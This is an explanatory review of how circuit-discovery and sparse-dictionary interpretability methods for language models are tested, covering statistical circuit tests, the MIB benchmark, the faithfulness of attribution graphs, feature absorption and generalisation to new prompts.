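Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the requirements for a good circuit into statistical tests. They applied these tests to two circuits in compiled models and to four that researchers had found in trained models: IOI, greater-than, a circuit for completing Python documentation, and a small induction circuit. The compiled circuits passed all three strict tests.

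| Test | Requirement | Trained-model circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to score higher | none |
| Independence | with the circuit disabled, the remaining model's scores are unrelated to the full model's | induction |
| Minimality | every connection matters more than one added at random | induction, Python documentation |

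The IOI and greater-than circuits failed all three tests. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections and about half of the greater-than circuit's without making either circuit less faithful.

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model, not by how much, so even a circuit that was only 1% weaker on every prompt would fail. A circuit can also pass the equivalence or independence test despite a real violation, because it passes whenever the test finds no significant one. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests miss real violations.

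The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so their scores are not due to chance. Disabling any of the four circuits did more damage than disabling an equally large random part of the rest of the model.

But damage alone is a poor measure of a circuit's quality. For the IOI and greater-than tasks, corrupting the circuit did more harm than corrupting the entire model when the researchers inserted values from a corrupted prompt, but not when they inserted zeros. This is probably because a fully corrupted model behaves as it would on the corrupted prompt, while a partly corrupted one receives conflicting information and can do worse.

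### Benchmark results

It is hard to tell whether a new method is better than an old one when every study uses its own test. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) published a common benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*). Its tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B.

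A single circuit's score depends on its size, so the benchmark scores a method on circuits of many sizes. Let $f(k)$ be the faithfulness of a circuit that contains a share $k$ of the model's connections, calculated with the same formula that Marks and colleagues used. The benchmark has two measures:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(k)\rvert\,dk .$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is high if the circuits do the task well. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is low if the circuits behave like the full model, including where the model performs badly. The table gives the CMD for some of the methods.

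| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Llama | Arithmetic, Llama | Hard science questions, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Whole components, attribution patching | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Whole components, integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Connections, attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Connections, integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

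Circuits made of selected connections clearly did better than circuits made of whole components. Part of this gap arises because the benchmark counts a whole component as all of its outgoing connections when measuring size, so a few components are enough to reach a small circuit's size limit. The comparison therefore shows that a list of heads is a less compact description of what the model needs for the task, not that the list is wrong.

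A good score also doesn't guarantee that the method has found the right connections. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to use a known circuit for IOI and tested how well each method ranked the model's connections. The best method ranked a true connection above a false one 81% of the time. Patching each connection exactly gave only 28%, below the 44% for random scores. They suggest this may be because they used fewer examples for exact patching, which is slow, and because it tests connections one at a time.

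A circuit with a high CPR score can favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition based on the benchmark. For IOI in Gemma-2, one existing method has a CPR of 3.20, so its circuits preferred the right name on average about three times as strongly as the full model. Such circuits leave out components that lower the right answer's logit, such as GPT-2's Negative Name Movers. They are useful for finding what helps the model, but they give a distorted picture of what the model does.

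Three teams entered the circuit part of the competition. One combined the scores of several methods and raised the CPR for IOI in GPT-2 from 1.85 to 2.43. Another discarded connections whose effects changed sign between samples of the data. This gave some of the best CMD scores, but its CMD on multiple-choice questions in Llama was 0.45, worse than the 0.14 of an existing method. Methods have little room to improve on IOI, where several already have a CMD of 0.03 or less. They have more room on the hard science questions, but Arad and colleagues list no results for the new methods on those questions.

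### Do features beat neurons?

The benchmark's other part tests whether a set of features represents a particular variable. For 17 + 25, for example, one variable is whether to carry a one from the units to the tens. The researcher chooses features that might represent it and replaces their values with those from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If the features do represent the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

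Mueller and colleagues found that SAE features did no better on such tests than "neurons", their term for the ordinary coordinates of any activation vector. The best method was distributed alignment search, which learns directions for the variable from labelled examples. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, rather than being small dictionaries trained only for the test.

This result and that of Marks and colleagues, who needed far fewer features than coordinates to explain subject-verb agreement, can both be true. Marks and colleagues measured how few units can reproduce a behaviour, while the benchmark measures whether some selection of units matches a variable chosen by the researcher. A dictionary could do well on the first test and badly on the second if it divides the variable among many specific features. The model may also not use the researcher's variable at all. In addition,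 a method trained to find that variable has an advantage over one that isn't.

Arora and colleagues also found that neurons inside the MLP layers do almost as well as features on the agreement task, so there is currently no good evidence that features are generally better than neurons at reproducing a model's output.

### Does the substitute model compute in the same way?

Ameisen and colleagues use the term *mechanistic faithfulness* for how closely the replacement model behind an attribution graph matches the original model's responses to changes. Completeness and replacement scores don't measure this, because they reflect only how much of the graph comes from error nodes.

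In one test, researchers switched off a feature in the original model and measured how much the activations of later features changed. They compared these changes with the influence the graph assigned to each pair of features. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.72. The graph is therefore a good guide to which connections to test, but it ranks some of them wrongly. A feature's influence along all paths to the output predicted the effect of removing it better than its activation or direct edges did.

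In a second test, they made the same change in both models and compared the results one layer later. The effects had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These two figures fit together. If a predicted change has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the real one, the error can't be lower than

$$1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36,$$

even if the predicted change has the best possible size. An error of about 0.4 is close to this limit, so one layer after the change, the substitute seems to get the size of the effect roughly right and its direction somewhat wrong. This is only a rough calculation because both figures are averages.

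The errors compound over more layers. Errors in direction grow gradually, but errors in size become very large. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that normalisation is the cause, because the local replacement model keeps its scaling factors fixed after a change.

Both problems were at least slightly worse for larger dictionaries, although larger dictionaries leave less of the computation in error nodes. A researcher who picks a dictionary by its completeness score could therefore get a graph that accounts for more of the computation but predicts the effects of interventions less well. Long chains of features also need more checking than single steps.

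Individual case studies tend to look better than these averages. Ameisen and colleagues report that their interventions generally agreed with the graphs, with some deviations. But in such experiments, researchers can change a whole group of features at once and choose the layer where this has the most effect. A successful result shows that the group can influence the output as predicted, but it doesn't test every edge in the graph and is closer to a best case than a typical one.

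Failed interventions can also mislead, because several mechanisms may contribute to an output in parallel. Ameisen and colleagues therefore don't require every mechanism in a graph to be necessary for the output.

The simplified diagrams that people read have had less testing than the full graphs behind them. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure whether their diagrams are sufficient to produce the output, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting features, such as one that recognises a maths problem. This is a reasonable way to present a result, but scores for the full graph don't apply to the diagram.

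### Are the labels accurate?

A label that predicts a feature's activations well is still weak evidence about the model. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues in which features from randomly initialised transformers could score about as well as features from trained ones. Those untrained models have learned nothing, so these scores can't establish that a label describes something a model learned.

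A stronger test is to change the feature and see whether the output changes as the label predicts. Liu and Deng found features whose weights promote a group of related tokens, such as "trust" and "distrust", then switched off 100 of them per layer in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. In at least 88% of comparisons, this changed the associated token's logit more than switching off a similarly strong feature at the same position did. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 across layers, compared with at most 0.13 for the comparison features.

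This is good evidence for the labels of features that promote particular words. However, only about a quarter of the features in the Gemma models met the criteria, and that share depends on the thresholds Liu and Deng chose. Other features may mainly affect where heads attend, which a list of promoted tokens wouldn't show.

Birardi and Paulo tested labels for groups of features. They built attribution graphs in Gemma-2-2B for prompts like "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". They ran the model on several related prompts to find out what each feature responds to, then grouped the features under names such as "Texas" or "say Austin". If the names are right, suppressing one state's groups and amplifying another's should change the answer to the other state's capital.

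This worked for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states. Random sets with the same number of features in each layer succeeded for only 0.7%, so the result depends on which features are in the groups. When Dallas was the target, the automatic groups succeeded for 40 of 49 states, groups labelled by a person succeeded for 38, and features chosen for their high influence succeeded for at most 6.

The 72.8% success rate is a best case. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of groups and, if the default strength failed, searched for one that worked. They did the same for the random sets, so the comparison is fair, but a researcher should expect a lower rate from a single attempt.

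The Dallas result also shows that a graph can explain much more of the computation without much better labels. The automatic groups contained 458 features and had a replacement score of 0.53. The person's groups contained only 21 features and had a replacement score of 0.30, but they worked almost as well.

### Features that split, disappear or disagree

Even if every label is accurate, the dictionary may divide the computation differently from the model. In *feature splitting*, a common problem, a larger dictionary replaces a general feature with several specific ones. A "citation" feature might become separate features for citations in medicine, law and history. Splitting probably explains why Ameisen and colleagues found no feature active on all twelve of their "during" prompts. It also makes a single feature look less important than it is, because switching off one of the specific features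 leaves the others working.

*Absorption* is harder to notice. It occurs when a general feature is inactive in some of the cases its label describes because a more specific feature activates instead. A small calculation shows why training can cause this. Suppose a model represents any citation by adding a vector $g$ to its activations, and a numbered citation such as "[1]" by adding both $g$ and a second vector $s$. The two vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. The table compares two dictionaries that reconstruct both kinds of citation perfectly.

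| Dictionary | Active features at "(Smith 1998)" | Active features at "[1]" | Sparsity penalty at "[1]" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate: $g$ and $s$ | $g$ | $g$ and $s$ | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Absorbed: $g$ and $(g+s)/\sqrt{2}$ | $g$ | $(g+s)/\sqrt{2}$ | $\sqrt{2}$ ≈ 1.41 |

The second dictionary has a lower penalty, so training favours it. Its first feature is active on ordinary citations and would probably get the label "citation", but it is inactive on "[1]". A researcher studying citation markers could switch this feature off, find no effect, and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use a general representation of citations.

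A survey of superposition by a different group, also called Shi and colleagues, lists splitting and absorption among the documented failures of these methods. According to the survey, an SAE can score well on the usual evaluations while dividing one of the network's features into several. The survey also lists the instability of dictionaries that start from different random values. If two such dictionaries contain different features, a circuit built from one can't be the only correct description.

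Different types of dictionary can also point to different mechanisms, as per-layer and cross-layer transcoders did on the Copenhagen prompt. One way to deal with this is to repeat the analysis with a second dictionary and keep only the conclusions that both support. This wouldn't catch errors that both dictionaries share, such as absorption caused by the same sparsity penalty.

### Does the account hold on new prompts?

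A circuit can be faithful on the prompts used to find it but not on others. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found circuits on one task and tested them on another. The table shows the faithfulness scores for arithmetic and indirect object identification (IOI) in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on IOI |
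|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| IOI | 0.15 | 1.06 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.84 |

As expected, the arithmetic circuit can't do IOI. The last row is more worrying because a circuit of the same size, found on a mixture of the two tasks, did nearly as well on both, even though they are clearly different behaviours. A high faithfulness score therefore doesn't show that a single mechanism handles a whole set of prompts. When the prompts look alike, a circuit could combine several mechanisms without anyone noticing. Marks and colleagues, for example, found two mechanisms for predicting "to" in one group of texts.

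Methods can also work less well outside the examples used to develop them. Birardi and Paulo designed their grouping rules using questions about state capitals, then applied them unchanged to three other kinds of question. Swapping groups succeeded for 77.8% of pairs of fictional characters and their authors, 41.7% of pairs of products and company founders, and 18.9% of pairs of paintings and painters. The labels are informative for some of these questions, but the result for capitals overstates how well the method works in general.

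David reports a negative result on the forum LessWrong from a project in the SPAR research programme. The team applied Marks and colleagues' gradient method to GPT-2 small, using ordinary prompts instead of pairs designed for a grammatical test. They required each feature and edge in a circuit to add something to the explanation, starting with the feature that had the largest effect on the next token.

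| Prompt | Model's top prediction | What the most important feature promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright (C | ) | closing brackets and forms of "be" |
| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | Jordan | surnames of various Michaels |
| Make America Great | Again | capitalised transition words |
| To be or not to be, that is the | question | "question" |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | hello | computer code |

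The team judged that the feature fitted the prediction in only two of the five cases, the closing bracket and "question". Even in those two, the earlier features didn't help explain the prediction. The strongest inputs from each part of the previous layer were two features with no clear meaning and one for casual exclamations. Two of these three, including the exclamation feature, were the same for both prompts, and it is hard to see how that feature could explain both a closing bracket and a line from *Hamlet*.

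Five prompts in one small model are too few to reject the method, and the judgement about "Jordan" seems strict, since a feature for the surnames of Michaels could well be part of the explanation. The team also analysed single prompts, so the scores included anything that affected the prediction. Marks and colleagues compared pairs of prompts, which removes whatever the two have in common. Their success with subject-verb agreement is therefore compatible with this failure, but the failure suggests that the method is less useful for unplanned text.

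David concludes that circuits need dictionaries that cross layers, citing Anthropic's results on addition, but the team didn't test this on the same five prompts. Goodfire used a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small, and its features did not reproduce the known mechanism for the greater-than task. Better dictionaries may help, but there is little evidence that crossing layers solves the problem.

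The replication is useful partly because it had a clear standard for failure. Many circuit studies lack one, and a researcher who labels features after seeing the graph can usually find an explanation that fits. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) avoided this problem in a study of whether language models plan rhymes. According to Birardi and Paulo, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoder features and based the analysis on two conditions that could turn out to be false. The model must represent the planned word before writing it, and this representation must affect whether the model writes it.

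Suppose the first line of a couplet ends in "light" and the model ends the second with "night". A "night" feature active at the end of the first line would meet the first condition. But the model might activate this feature whenever it reads "light", because the two words often occur together, and choose the rhyme only at the end of the second line. The second condition tests for this. If the researcher suppresses the early feature and the model still writes "night" just as often, the feature wasn't a plan.

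Stating the conditions first also makes negative results informative. If a model meets neither condition, the researcher can report that this test found no planning, but only after checking that the dictionary has a "night" feature that is active when the model reads or writes "night" elsewhere. If the feature were missing or absorbed, a model that plans would look the same as one that doesn't.
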